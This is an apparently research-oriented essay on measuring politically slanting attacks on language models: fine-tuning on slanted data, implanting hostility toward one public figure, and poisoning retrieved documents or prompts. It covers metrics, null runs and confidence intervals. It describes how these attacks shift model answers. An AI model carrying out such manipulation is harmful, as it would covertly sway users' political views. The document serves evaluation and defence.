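An attacker may want a model to favour lower taxes, to disparage one senator, or to argue like a conservative on every subject. Testing for each goal requires different questions, so the tester has to decide what would count as a successful attack before choosing the questions.

The underlying dispute is about how closely a model's political answers on different topics are linked. A short test on one topic is enough only if answers on that topic fairly represent the rest. Otherwise, a tester who asks about one topic and reports that the attack "moved the model to the right" is claiming too much.

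### Training on one topic and testing on six

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, trained models on slanted answers about one topic and tested them on that topic and five others. They removed training questions that touched any of the other five, so a shift on those topics couldn't come from direct instruction. GPT-4 labelled each test answer as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1). A model's score on a topic was the average of these labels, so the largest possible shift was 2 points.

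In GPT-3.5 the slant spread to every topic. The table shows the scores after training on right-leaning answers about race. They are calculated from the published shares of each label.

| Test topic | Before | After | Shift to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (the trained topic) | −0.82 | +0.69 | 1.51 |
| Economy | −0.78 | +0.84 | 1.62 |
| Gender | −0.85 | +0.45 | 1.30 |
| Immigration | −0.29 | +0.78 | 1.07 |
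| Guns and crime | −0.11 | +0.83 | 0.94 |
| Science | −0.52 | +0.35 | 0.86 |

Answers on the economy moved further than answers on race, but the judge may explain the difference. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the right-leaning race answers in the researchers' own dataset as neutral, so those answers would score only about +0.50, while the right-leaning economy answers would score +0.88. Scores on different topics are therefore not quite comparable. The science result is striking for the same reason. The dataset's right-leaning science answers would score +0.34, so a model trained only on race answered science questions about as far to the right as text written to be right-leaning.

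Llama 2 7B shifted less consistently across topics. Training on right-leaning immigration answers moved it 0.90 points to the right on immigration and 0.64 on race, but 0.20 to the left on guns. Its share of left-leaning answers on guns stayed at 52%, while right-leaning answers fell from 46% to 27% and neutral ones rose from 2% to 21%. So the model became more neutral on guns, which the average score shows as a move to the left.

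To test whether their models had merely picked up phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan, Chen and colleagues gave them the Political Compass questions and had Claude 3 Sonnet classify the answers. The right-trained versions of GPT-3.5 still moved right by 0.63 to 0.89 points, but those of Llama 2 moved by only 0.03 to 0.34. This suggests that the spread in GPT-3.5 is real but the rightward spread in Llama 2 is fragile.

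Another reason for caution is that the main test prompt asked for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology". This measured which side a model picks when told to pick one, and the same model might have stayed neutral with an ordinary user. Both models are also long out of date.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside four newer but small models. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of each model and compared their neurons, the small computing units in the network. About 4% of neurons behaved differently between the two versions on all six topics, and under 1% were tied to particular topics. When the researchers copied the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning version into a model without this political training, its answers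 moved right on all topics. Copying the activity of the topic-specific neurons mainly moved the answers on that topic.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the training while preventing the general neurons from changing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the typical shift on untrained topics fell by a third, from about 0.63 to 0.42, while the model still shifted on the trained topic. (They call this a 20% reduction, apparently because the score fell by 0.2 points.) A shift on one topic and a shift across all topics are therefore partly separate inside the model, and a tester can't work out the size of one from the other.

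### Broad shifts that may not be worldviews

Graham and colleagues measured breadth by counting the categories of question on which the model's average lean changed by a statistically significant amount after training. GPT-4.1 versions trained on slanted economics answers moved in the direction of that slant on most categories, including criminal justice and everyday subjects such as vacation planning. Control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved.

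Counting the political categories in which a model shifted can show differences that one model's headline result hides. When the researchers diluted the slanted economics data with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-trained model still shifted in all ten categories, but the right-trained one shifted in only two. How far the slant spreads also depends on the model. With undiluted data, the average shift across categories was 0.19 to the right and 0.17 to the left for GPT-4.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.04 and 0.09 for the smaller Gemma 3 12B.

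A count covers only the categories somebody thought to include, a limitation Graham and colleagues acknowledge. Movement in many categories also isn't proof of a worldview. Their right-trained models even became more likely to choose "right" over "left" at a fork in the road, or "clockwise" over "counterclockwise". Across 160 such questions, GPT-4.1 chose the right-coded direction 47% of the time before training, 54% to 55% after right-leaning training, and 39% to 42% after left-leaning training. The researchers suspect the cause is a shallow association between words. Policy questions that don't use the words "left" or "right" are a better test of whether political positions have moved.

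A model's answers can also change on many questions without shifting to the left or right. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5 32B, one on the team preferences of a "coastal" fan and the other on those of a "southern" fan, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Each model rated its agreement with nine political questions from 0 to 9. On eight of the nine, the original model put at least 95% of its probability on a single digit. Both trained versions spread their ratings more widely, and the centre of the ratings moved on some questions, but neither version leaned clearly left or right and the two mostly resembled each other. Counting changed answers would have given this training a high score, even though it had only made the model's answers less settled.

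### A stance toward one person

In *Propaganda AI*, Min and colleagues implanted a negative stance toward a much narrower target, a single public figure. Their test had 100 questions about this person's career, public statements, music and fashion, and 100 control questions on other topics. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer's sentiment from 1 to 5, along with its tone and negativity.

In Mistral 7B, which shifted most, 88% of the answers about the person scored 1 or 2, while 71% of the control answers scored 4 or 5. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B shifted least, but its answers still averaged 2.4 on the person and 3.4 on the controls. Answers to questions that weren't about the person changed by at most 2 percentage points. A version of each model trained on scrambled labels behaved like the untouched model.

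The attack succeeded by the attacker's standard, though a tester looking for a new worldview would have called it a failure. But the main figure is a gap between answers to two sets of questions, not a shift from a baseline. Even before an attack, a model may speak less warmly of a controversial celebrity than of gardening, so to score the attack, the tester should subtract the untouched model's gap from the attacked model's, as with the treatment gap in an equal-treatment test.

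The controls also had little to do with the target, so they can't show whether the hostility spread to people or policies associated with it. If the target were a senator, the tester would want questions about the senator's allies, rivals in the other party, and the senator's policies with the name removed. An attack that lowered the ratings of every politician in one party would be far more partisan than one that lowered only a single politician's.

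### Coverage and why it can mislead

A cluster of questions around one subject is broader than a single opinion but narrower than a whole worldview. In *DiscourseFlip*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on systems that look up documents, using 40 root topics with an average of 146 connected questions each. For the root topic of whether there is an AI bubble in the stock market, connected questions might concern Microsoft's shares or the dot-com crash. A language model scored the position of each answer as 0, 1 or 2.

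Their coverage measure is the share of connected questions whose score moves in the target direction:

coverage = questions that moved toward the target / all connected questions

Coverage suits an attacker who would rather tilt many neighbouring answers than overturn the answer to the main question. Unlike an average, it doesn't reflect how far answers moved or whether some moved the other way. On a scale from −10 to +10, an attack that moved 80 of 100 answers by half a point and left the rest unchanged would have 80% coverage but an average shift of only 0.4 points.

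Gong and colleagues report a real case in which two systems had nearly the same coverage, the share of answers that moved toward the target, but one had an average shift less than half as large. With the same retriever (the component that finds documents) and a supportive target, coverage was 27.1% when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and 26.9% when Qwen3 8B did. The average shifts were 16.7% for Llama and 7.5% for Qwen3.

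Movement away from the target must explain part of this. Every answer that counts toward coverage moved by at least one step, so 27 such answers in 100 add at least 27 steps. If another 19 answers each moved one step away, the net gain is 8 steps, or 0.08 per question, close to the figure for Qwen3. (If the published percentages refer to the full two-step range instead, the net gain is about 15 steps, which still requires at least 12 backward ones.)

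Coverage also stays above zero even when an attack has no effect, because it counts accidental changes toward the target but not those away from it. In the same comparison, an earlier attack's documents reached Llama 3.1 for only 0.7% of questions, yet coverage was 4.5%, with an average shift of just 0.07%. Testers should compare coverage with that of a null run and report the share of answers that moved away from the target as well as the share that moved toward it.

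### When topics cancel out

The average can be just as misleading. In this invented example, two attacks each shift a model's answers on six topics by two points, and positive numbers indicate a shift to the right.

| Topic | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | +2 | +2 |
| Business regulation | +2 | +2 |
| Welfare spending | +2 | −2 |
| Abortion | −2 | +2 |
| Drug laws | −2 | −2 |
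| Policing | −2 | −2 |
| Mean shift | 0 | 0 |

Both attacks changed every answer, and both have a mean shift of zero and, if the target is the political right, coverage of 50%. The mean absolute change is 2 in both cases, which shows that answers changed but doesn't distinguish the attacks either.

The results by topic distinguish the two attacks. The first attack moved the model right on economics and left on social questions, which is roughly a libertarian position. If that was the attacker's goal, a worldview has moved, along an axis that the tester's left-right score doesn't measure. The second attack shows no such pattern, with an average of +0.67 on the three economic topics and −0.67 on the three social ones. A tester should group the topics before seeing the results, because with six topics they can nearly always find a story that fits afterwards.

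FlowingData relayed that Grok's answers had shifted mostly rightward on economics and leftward on social issues. This pattern resembled the first attack's but was less clear-cut.

Unattacked models also have offsetting positions. Aldahoul and colleagues scored models on eight issues from their voter survey and found that even the most moderate models were strongly partisan on some issues. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. GPT-4o, by contrast, was close to the average strong Democrat or further left on nearly every issue. Voters who look moderate overall may likewise hold centrist views or a mixture of strong ones, and political scientists still dispute which is more common.

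In open conversations, too, answers with a similar overall lean differed in other ways. On real questions from ChatGPT users, Grok 4.1 Fast gave 7.1 percentage points more liberal answers than conservative ones, almost the same as the 6.3 points for the original ChatGPT answers. But 81% of the ChatGPT answers were neutral, compared with 66% of Grok's. Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems. An attack that turned ChatGPT's answers into Grok's would hardly change the overall lean.

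Aldahoul and colleagues use the variance of the survey answers as a measure of inconsistency, but this doesn't solve the tester's problem. When every answer is coded as +1 (conservative) or −1 (liberal),

variance = 1 − mean²

so the variance follows entirely from the overall lean. A model with 23 answers on each side has a variance of 1 whether its conservative answers are all about policing and taxes or scattered at random. Only scores for separate topics can tell the two apart.

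### A temporary role or a lasting change

The breadth of a shift doesn't show how long it will last. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, seven open models answered the 62 Political Compass statements while playing each of 200,000 invented people, such as a historian from Ankara. Adding the political label "right-authoritarian" to the descriptions moved the three largest models by 4.7 to 5.6 points on the economic axis and by 6.9 to 7.2 on the social axis, each of which runs from −10 to +10.

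Those are very large shifts across a whole questionnaire, and they happened without any retraining. The same model would return to its usual position if given the statements without a persona. The persona's label doesn't guarantee the direction of the shift, either. "Left-libertarian" moved three of the four smaller models to the right on economics, Qwen2.5 7B by 2.8 points.

Temporary context doesn't always shift answers across so many subjects. Graham and colleagues put five of their economics answers in GPT-4.1's prompt as examples to follow. This reproduced most of the shift that training had caused on economics, but usually much less of it on other subjects, and very little for the right-leaning answers. The contrast with the personas makes sense, because a label such as "right-authoritarian" covers every subject, whereas five answers about economics include no positions on the others.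 A tester therefore can't tell from the breadth of a shift whether the attack retrained the model or only changed its prompt.

Persistence has to be measured separately, by asking the same questions in a fresh conversation without the attacker's text:

persistence = shift in a fresh conversation / shift during the attack

If a role-play prompt shifts a model's answers by 4 points and the shift in a fresh conversation is 0.2 points, persistence is 5% (0.2 / 4). In that case, the attack changed the model's answers within one conversation rather than the model itself.

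What counts as a fresh test depends on the route of the attack. Slanted training stays in the model, so it should show in every user's new conversations. Stored information about a user can follow that user into new conversations without affecting anyone else, so a fresh test needs a second account. Planted documents affect answers only while the system can still find them, and only on questions that lead to them.

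A changed system prompt affects every new conversation until the operator replaces it, so the resulting shift can be widespread but brief. According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, one update moved Grok's answers sharply left after the chatbot's antisemitic posts in July 2025, and xAI reversed the change days later. Anyone who tested Grok only during those days would have got the direction of that summer's trend wrong, so people testing a live product need to record the date of each test and repeat it over time.

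### A test set in four parts

To separate these cases, a tester can divide the questions into four groups before running the attack. For an attack on a model's answers about rent control, they might be:

- **Target topics:** rent control itself, in varied wording.
- **Related topics:** zoning, eviction rules and public housing.
- **Unrelated political topics:** abortion, policing, immigration and foreign policy.
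- **Non-political controls:** matters of taste with no obvious political side, such as jigsaw puzzles.

The control questions show whether an attack's effect is confined to politics. Testing whether the attack's political content caused that effect still requires a non-political control attack.

Each question should go into its own conversation, because a model that has just defended landlords may keep its next answer consistent with that defense. The tester should ask every question several times with and without the attack, then again after removing the attacker's text. Evidence of a broad shift depends more on the number of topics than on the number of questions. Two hundred questions about abortion give a precise score for abortion, but they cover only one topic unrelated to the attack.

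The table gives the most likely reading of each pattern.

| Target | Related | Unrelated political | Controls | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Steady | Steady | Steady | One opinion changed |
| Moves | Moves the same way | Steady | Steady | The slant spread within one policy area |
| Moves | Moves the same way | Most topics move the same way | Steady | The worldview moved toward the target |
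| Moves | Mixed | Mixed | Steady | Either a worldview on another axis or unsettled answers |
| Steady | Moves | Steady | Steady | The attack worked around the main question |
| Moves | Moves | Moves | Moves | The model changed in some general way |

For the mixed pattern, the tester can check whether the directions make sense for the groups of topics chosen in advance, and whether they recur when the test is repeated. A libertarian shift should show much the same directions each time. A model that has become erratic, like the ones trained on sports preferences, should give more widely spread answers without consistently favoring one side.

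The last row is easy to mistake for a great success. In a separate experiment, Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false food-safety advice and scored its answers from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous). Its health answers moved by 0.88, but its answers to control questions also moved by 0.59, and it scored 16 percentage points lower on a maths test. When controls move that much, part of the apparent political shift may be damage to the model or a change of tone, so the tester should check the model's general ability before concluding that the attack changed its worldview.

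Testing in fresh conversations then shows how long the shift in each row lasts. If answers on all the political topics move under a system prompt and return to baseline without it, the model took on a political role for as long as the instruction lasted. If only the answers on rent control move, but they stay moved for every user in every new conversation, the attack was narrow and lasting. That could matter more to a city about to vote on rent control than a broad shift that ends with the chat.

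## How large a shift counts as a successful attack

After choosing the questions, a tester has to decide how far the model's answers must shift for an attack to count as a success. Most attack studies measure success by a flip rate or an average shift, and either number can make a weak attack look strong.

### Two ways to score the same answers

Chen and colleagues report both numbers for FlippedRAG, their attack on systems that look up documents. They used 30 controversial questions from the debate site ProCon.org, such as whether schools should use corporal punishment. A language model classified each answer as opposing the proposition (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). The attacker aimed for support in half the tests and opposition in the other half.

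Their "opinion manipulation success rate" is a flip rate, and their "average stance variation" is an average shift:

flip rate = questions whose answer moved toward the target / all questions

average shift = sum of all movement toward the target, minus all movement away / all questions

This flip rate counts partial shifts as well as full reversals, so an answer that moves from opposing the target position to neutral is a flip. An answer that already matched the target position can't flip. If 10 of the 30 answers match it before the attack, the highest possible flip rate is 67%.

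The table comparing language models shows a flip rate of 53.33% and an average shift of 0.67 when Contriever is the retriever, Llama 3 8B writes the answers and support is the target. This means that 16 of the 30 answers moved toward the target, and the net movement across all 30 was 20 steps. Across all 24 combinations of retriever, language model and target, flip rates ranged from 30% to 57% and average shifts from 0.23 to 0.70.

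The table comparing FlippedRAG with rival attacks gives a flip rate of 63.33% and an average shift of 0.70 for the same combination. The difference is only three questions, but it affects which attack looks best. PoisonedRAG, a rival attack, scored 56.67% and 0.76, which beats FlippedRAG's first pair of figures on both measures. With the second pair, FlippedRAG has the higher flip rate, though PoisonedRAG still has the larger average shift.

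### How many answers flip with no attack

Language models choose their words partly at random, so some answers change when a tester repeats the same questions. To measure this, Chen and colleagues did a null run, putting the same questions to the untampered system twice. The flip rate was 6.7% with Llama 3 and Vicuna and 10% with Mixtral, or two to three questions in 30. The average shifts were close to zero, between −0.03 and 0.07.

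These figures are enough to dismiss GARAG, a rival attack designed to make systems give wrong factual answers. When the target was support, it had a flip rate of 10% and an average shift of 0.03, about the same as with no attack.

The right null rate depends on the model. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked their models each question with politically loaded terms five times. Free-text answers crossed the neutral midpoint between repeats on none of these questions for GPT-6 Luna, but on 10.4% of them for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A tester who used Luna's null rate for DeepSeek would mistake a lot of chance movement for the effect of an attack.

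A null run must also choose questions by the same rules as the attack run. If a tester keeps only the questions on which the model's first answer opposed the target, any answer that changes on a second run must move toward the target, so even the average shift will be positive without an attack. To avoid this, the tester can use one run to choose the questions and another to set the baseline.

### When flips in both directions cancel out

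The two measures differ most for a prompt injection attack that Chen and colleagues tested as a baseline. When the target was support, the attack's flip rate was 26.67%, but its average shift was only 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 2. Eight answers moved toward the target by at least one step each, but the net movement was one step, so the other answers must have moved at least seven steps in total away from the target.

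The table shows this calculation for several tests, all of which used Contriever and Llama 3. The FlippedRAG row uses the figures from the comparison of language models.

| Test | Flip rate | Average shift | Answers that flipped | Net steps toward target | Minimum steps away from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlippedRAG, target support | 53.33% | 0.67 | 16 | 20 | 0 |
| PoisonedRAG, target support | 56.67% | 0.76 | 17 | 23 | 0 |
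| Prompt injection, target opposition | 50.00% | 0.47 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Prompt injection, target support | 26.67% | 0.03 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| GARAG, target support | 10.00% | 0.03 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No attack | 6.7% | −0.03 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reverse movement also occurs with their own attack, and suggest that randomness may be part of the cause. A flip rate ignores it completely. A tester can include it by calculating a net rate:

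net rate = share of answers that moved toward the target − share that moved away

An answer can move at most two steps, so the seven steps away from the target in the prompt injection test came from at least four answers. The net rate was therefore at most 13%, and it was 3% if seven answers each moved one step away. Even the split most favourable to the attack, with eight answers moving toward the target and four away, is weak evidence, because twelve tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time.

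An attack can make a model's answers more erratic without pushing them to one side. Subtracting the null run's flip rate would not have exposed this problem, because the null run only measures how much answers change without an attack. The subtraction still leaves about 20 percentage points (26.67% minus 6.7%).

In other tests, subtracting the reversals in the unexpected direction barely changes the rate. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped politically loaded terms, 7.2% of pairs of free-text answers reversed in the expected direction and 0.3% in the opposite direction, for a net rate of 6.9%.

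### Subtracting the clean state

*Topic-FlipRAG* measures "average stance variation", the average absolute change in an answer's stance score. Because the changes are absolute, random ones add up instead of cancelling out. The average was about 0.24 even with no attack, so the paper subtracts this baseline from the 0.49 it measured under its own attack.

The subtraction reduces the scores of weaker attacks by a much larger proportion. When the target was opposition and Qwen2.5 wrote the answers, an older attack called PAT had a raw score of 0.28, more than half of Topic-FlipRAG's 0.49. Subtracting 0.24 from each leaves 0.04 and 0.25, so PAT was about a sixth as strong.

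Subtracting the clean score doesn't fully correct a measure that averages the absolute size of changes. If chance moves every answer on a scale from −10 to +10 by one point, up or down with equal probability, the clean score is 1. Suppose an attack then adds half a point toward the target, so the changes become +1.5 and −0.5. Their average size is still 1, so subtracting the clean score gives an effect of zero. The average signed change is 0.5, which is the attack's actual effect. A tester who knows the attacker's target direction should therefore use signed changes.

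### Ordinary wording as a yardstick

A null run shows whether a shift is larger than chance would produce, but such a shift can still be trivial. To judge its size, the tester can compare it with shifts that users cause without attacking the model.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues built the POLI-SHIFT dataset to measure such shifts. It covers ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, with 23 topic-country combinations because some topics don't apply in all three countries. The baseline questions come from national election surveys. For each combination, the researchers then wrote five pairs of questions whose wording differed only in loaded terms. One question about military aid mentioned the Ukrainian government and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", while the other mentioned "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". Another set of questions contained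 loaded premises, such as that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, or that they take jobs from American workers.

Ten models answered questions in multiple-choice and free-text form. The researchers scored the stance of the answers on a five-point scale, using LLM judges for the free text. On average, answers differed by 0.74 points when the questions used loaded terms from opposing sides, and by 1.14 points when they used loaded premises.

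These averages hide big differences. The gap from loaded terms ranged from 0.28 points on immigration to 1.10 on Gaza. Overall, loaded terms reversed a model's side 16.9% of the time for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% of the time for closed ones, but most of the closed models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna. It switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while the other two closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each did so in at most 0.9%.

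The figure for terms is the better measure, because part of the premise effect in the multiple-choice format came from models that agreed with the statements of both sides. Those models had accepted whatever they read rather than changed their position on a policy.

A tester also has to be careful about what the gaps compare. Both are distances between two loaded versions of a question, whereas an attack test compares attacked answers with unattacked ones. The closer equivalent is the distance from the survey baseline. Averaged over terms and premises, that was 0.74 points for language from the side the researchers labelled "pro" and 0.23 points for language from the other side. (The first figure matches the gap for terms only by coincidence.)

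As a share of the scale's length, the gap for terms is about 19% and the gap for premises about 29%. Chen and colleagues put FlippedRAG's overall average shift at about 0.46 on a two-point range, or 23%. On this rough comparison, a purpose-built attack moved answers about as far as a change from one side's vocabulary to the other's. But the models were different, and a three-category scale can turn a mild change of tone into a whole step. A fair comparison would use the same model, questions and judge for both:

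relative strength = average shift under the attack / average shift caused by loaded wording

### Should an attack weaker than ordinary wording count?

Arguably, a shift shouldn't count as a successful attack if a user can move the answer further through an ordinary choice of words, such as typing "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants". Counting shifts that small would make almost every model look compromised.

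Comparing the size of an attack's shift with the shift caused by users' wording doesn't account for who is affected. Users from different sides choose different words, so the shifts they cause partly cancel across the population. An attack on shared documents or a system prompt pushes everyone who asks in the same direction, including people who took care to ask neutrally. A quarter-point shift for every user could matter more than a one-point shift for the few who use loaded terms.

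Using the shift caused by ordinary wording as the threshold would also make the least stable models appear the most secure. The more loaded terms shift a model's slant, the larger the shift an attack would need to cause before it counted as successful.

It therefore makes sense to ask separately whether an attack has an effect and how large that effect is. An attack has an effect if it moves answers toward the target by more than both the null run and a suitable control do. The tester can then use the attack's relative strength to judge whether the effect is large. For example, a tester could report that an attack reliably moved answers to the right, about a third as far as loaded wording does.

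### How precise a result from 30 questions is

A flip rate of 53.33% sounds more exact than it is. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a margin of error on a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 16 flips in 30 questions, the interval runs from about 36% to 70%. The attack might flip about a third of all such questions or more than two-thirds, and the 63.33% from the other table is well inside the range.

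Many researchers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is unreliable when the rate is near 0% or 100%. Rates in null runs are usually near 0%. For two flips in 30, the simple formula gives an interval from −2% to 16%, while the Wilson interval is 2% to 21%. For no flips in 30, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that answers never change, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 11%.

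Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the simple formula on simulated results from 3 to 100 questions. Its intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or a Bayesian method. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses Wilson intervals for yes-or-no scores.

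Dividing the questions into smaller groups makes the flip rates less certain. Chen and colleagues report that FlippedRAG had its greatest effect on questions about government. With Llama 3 as the model and support as the target stance, the flip rates were 61.53% for government and 33.33% for health, which correspond to 8 of 13 questions and 3 of 9. The Wilson intervals are 36% to 82% and 12% to 65%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

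### Comparing answers question by question

The cheapest way to gain precision is to use the fact that the tester asked the same questions before and after the attack. Some questions draw left-leaning answers and others right-leaning ones, whether or not anyone attacks the model. Subtracting the scores question by question removes that variation:

standard error of the shift = √((SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂) / n)

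SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the scores before and after the attack, and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. For 100 questions scored from −10 to +10, with both standard deviations at 4 and a correlation of 0.8, the margin of error is 0.5 points for the paired comparison, but 1.1 points if the tester treats the two batches as unrelated.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for comparing two models on one benchmark, and testing a model with and without an attack is the same kind of comparison. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models, which would suit a tester who runs several attacks on the same questions.

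The number of questions can also give a false sense of precision. For Topic-FlipRAG, a language model wrote up to 40 related questions per topic, including two that ask whether binge-watching is addictive or relaxing and what people think of binge-watching trends. Documents that sway the answer to one will probably sway the answer to the other, so the two answers are not independent evidence. If each topic has m questions, and shifts on the same topic have a correlation of ρ,

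effective number of questions = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 200 questions spread over ten topics and ρ at 0.3, the test is worth about 30 independent questions.

The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors by topic, which means calculating them from the variation between topics. Miller found that this made the errors up to three times larger on real benchmarks with grouped questions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues clustered the errors for their 40 estimates of wording and premise effects, and 38 remained statistically significant. One exception was Command A's premise effect of 0.37 points in the multiple-choice format, whose p-value rose from 0.017 to 0.102. With as few as ten topics, even clustered errors may be too small. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave reliable intervals in small tests.

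### How many topics a small shift requires

Before running a test, the tester can calculate how many questions it needs. Miller's formula is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest shift the tester wants to detect, and ω² measures how much the true shift varies between questions. σ₁² and σ₂² measure the random variation between repeated answers to the same question before and after the attack, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of repeats. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

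The table applies this to a scale from 0 to 2. It assumes that σ₁² and σ₂² are both 0.12, which would produce about as much chance movement as in Topic-FlipRAG's clean state. It also assumes that ω² is 0.40, which is a guess.

| Smallest shift to detect | Topics needed, one answer per question | Topics needed, five answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.30 | 56 | 40 |
| 0.20 | 126 | 88 |
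| 0.10 | 503 | 352 |

The formula requires independent questions, so the table assumes one question per topic and gives the number of topics needed. Thirty topics are plenty to detect a shift as large as FlippedRAG's best results but far too few to detect a shift of 0.1. A weak attack's effect may also vary less between topics, which would make ω² smaller, so the tester would need fewer topics.

Repeating each question helps, but even with unlimited repeats the last row would require about 315 topics, because repeats can't reduce the variation between topics. The tester should average the repeats for each question before calculating the margin of error. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, warns that counting every repeat as a separate observation makes the margin too small. Miller also advises against turning down the model's randomness setting to get steadier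 answers. That changes the behaviour under test, and users will see the model at its normal setting.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

With enough questions, almost any shift becomes statistically significant, so significance alone isn't enough to call an attack successful. Before the experiment, the tester should choose the smallest shift that would matter, then count the attack as successful only if the entire confidence interval lies above that threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 and the measured shift is 0.40 with a margin of 0.15, the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.55 and the attack counts as successful. With a threshold of 0.3, which falls inside the interval, the same result would be inconclusive.

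A tester who has already seen the result could get either verdict by choosing between those thresholds, choosing between flip rate and average shift, or dropping awkward topics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues registered their hypotheses publicly before collecting data. One hypothesis was that framing effects would be stronger in free text than in multiple choice. For loaded terms, nine of the ten models showed the opposite, and the researchers reported that their prediction had failed.

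Running many tests creates a similar temptation. If an attack with no effect is tested on 24 combinations of retriever, model and target, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, about one will look successful by luck on average. *evalci* corrects for this across every comparison the tester made, including those a paper might otherwise leave out.

### What to do with refusals

A refusal has no stance, so the tester needs a rule for scoring it. In this invented example, 40 of a model's 100 answers lean left (−1), 20 are neutral (0) and 40 lean right (+1). After an attack, the model refuses 30 of the questions that had received left-leaning answers, and its other answers stay the same.

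| Rule | Average before | Average after | Shift to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave refusals out | 0 | +0.43 | 0.43 |
| Count refusals as neutral | 0 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| Compare only questions answered both times | +0.43 | +0.43 | 0 |

The attack moved no answers to the right, but it made the model refuse most of the questions it had previously given left-leaning answers to. The last rule most clearly measures whether stances changed, but it misses this effect entirely unless the tester also reports the refusals. Counting refusals as neutral would also produce a flip rate of 30%, even though all of those flips would be refusals.

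A model's refusal rate can differ with the user's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models survey questions along with an invented user's biography. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% of the prompts when the user was conservative, 16.2% when the user was liberal and 11.9% when the user was politically neutral. Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% for conservative users and 3.1% for liberal ones.

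The researchers retried each failed prompt up to five times before excluding it. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 41% of the biography prompts still had no usable rating, mostly because the model wrote an overview of the issue without choosing a number. Ratings were missing more often for conservative users (47%) than for liberal ones (37%). The estimated effect of the user's ideology was 1.06 points with every available answer but 0.90 with only matched questions, so the researchers dropped the model from that part of the study.

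A tester should therefore write down the refusal rule in advance and report refusals before and after the attack, separately for each political side. It also helps to calculate the shift twice, once with all the missing answers set to one end of the scale and once with them set to the other. On the scale in the example, five missing answers out of 100 make the two results differ by 0.1 points, which may be tolerable. With 40 missing, the results differ by 0.8 points, and the tester can't conclude much about stance.

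### Whether the model still does its ordinary work

An attacker usually wants the system to keep working, since people stop using a chatbot that gives bad answers and its operator starts looking for the cause. An attack that shifts political answers by half a point without affecting anything else is therefore more dangerous than one that achieves the same shift by severely degrading the model.

Chen and colleagues say that FlippedRAG does not harm answers on other subjects because ordinary questions have too little in common with the targeted ones. That is plausible for a handful of altered documents, but they measured their published question-answering scores, such as 33.65% exact matches on a set of factual questions, without an attack. To show that the attack preserves quality, a tester has to compare answers to ordinary questions before and after it, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did with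 their news summaries.

The tester should show that any drop in accuracy is smaller than some acceptable limit. Finding no statistically significant drop isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large one. Suppose a model answers 500 factual questions with and without the attack. With the attack, it gets 12 wrong that it got right without it, and 8 right that it got wrong without it. Accuracy has fallen by 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The true drop is therefore unlikely to exceed 3 points, which is acceptable if the tester had set the limit at 5 points, but not at 2.

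## Whether to measure the model's answers or the readers' opinions

An attack can shift a model's political answers by much more than chance would explain, and leave its performance on ordinary tasks intact, without changing any reader's opinions. People disagree about whether such an attack has succeeded.

On one view, an attack that changes a model's answers but not its readers' opinions has failed. Someone who slants a chatbot's answers about a tax proposal presumably wants to change how people vote, and the answers are only a means to that end. Aldahoul and colleagues write that whatever ideology a model expresses is "consequential only insofar as it affects the humans who interact with it".

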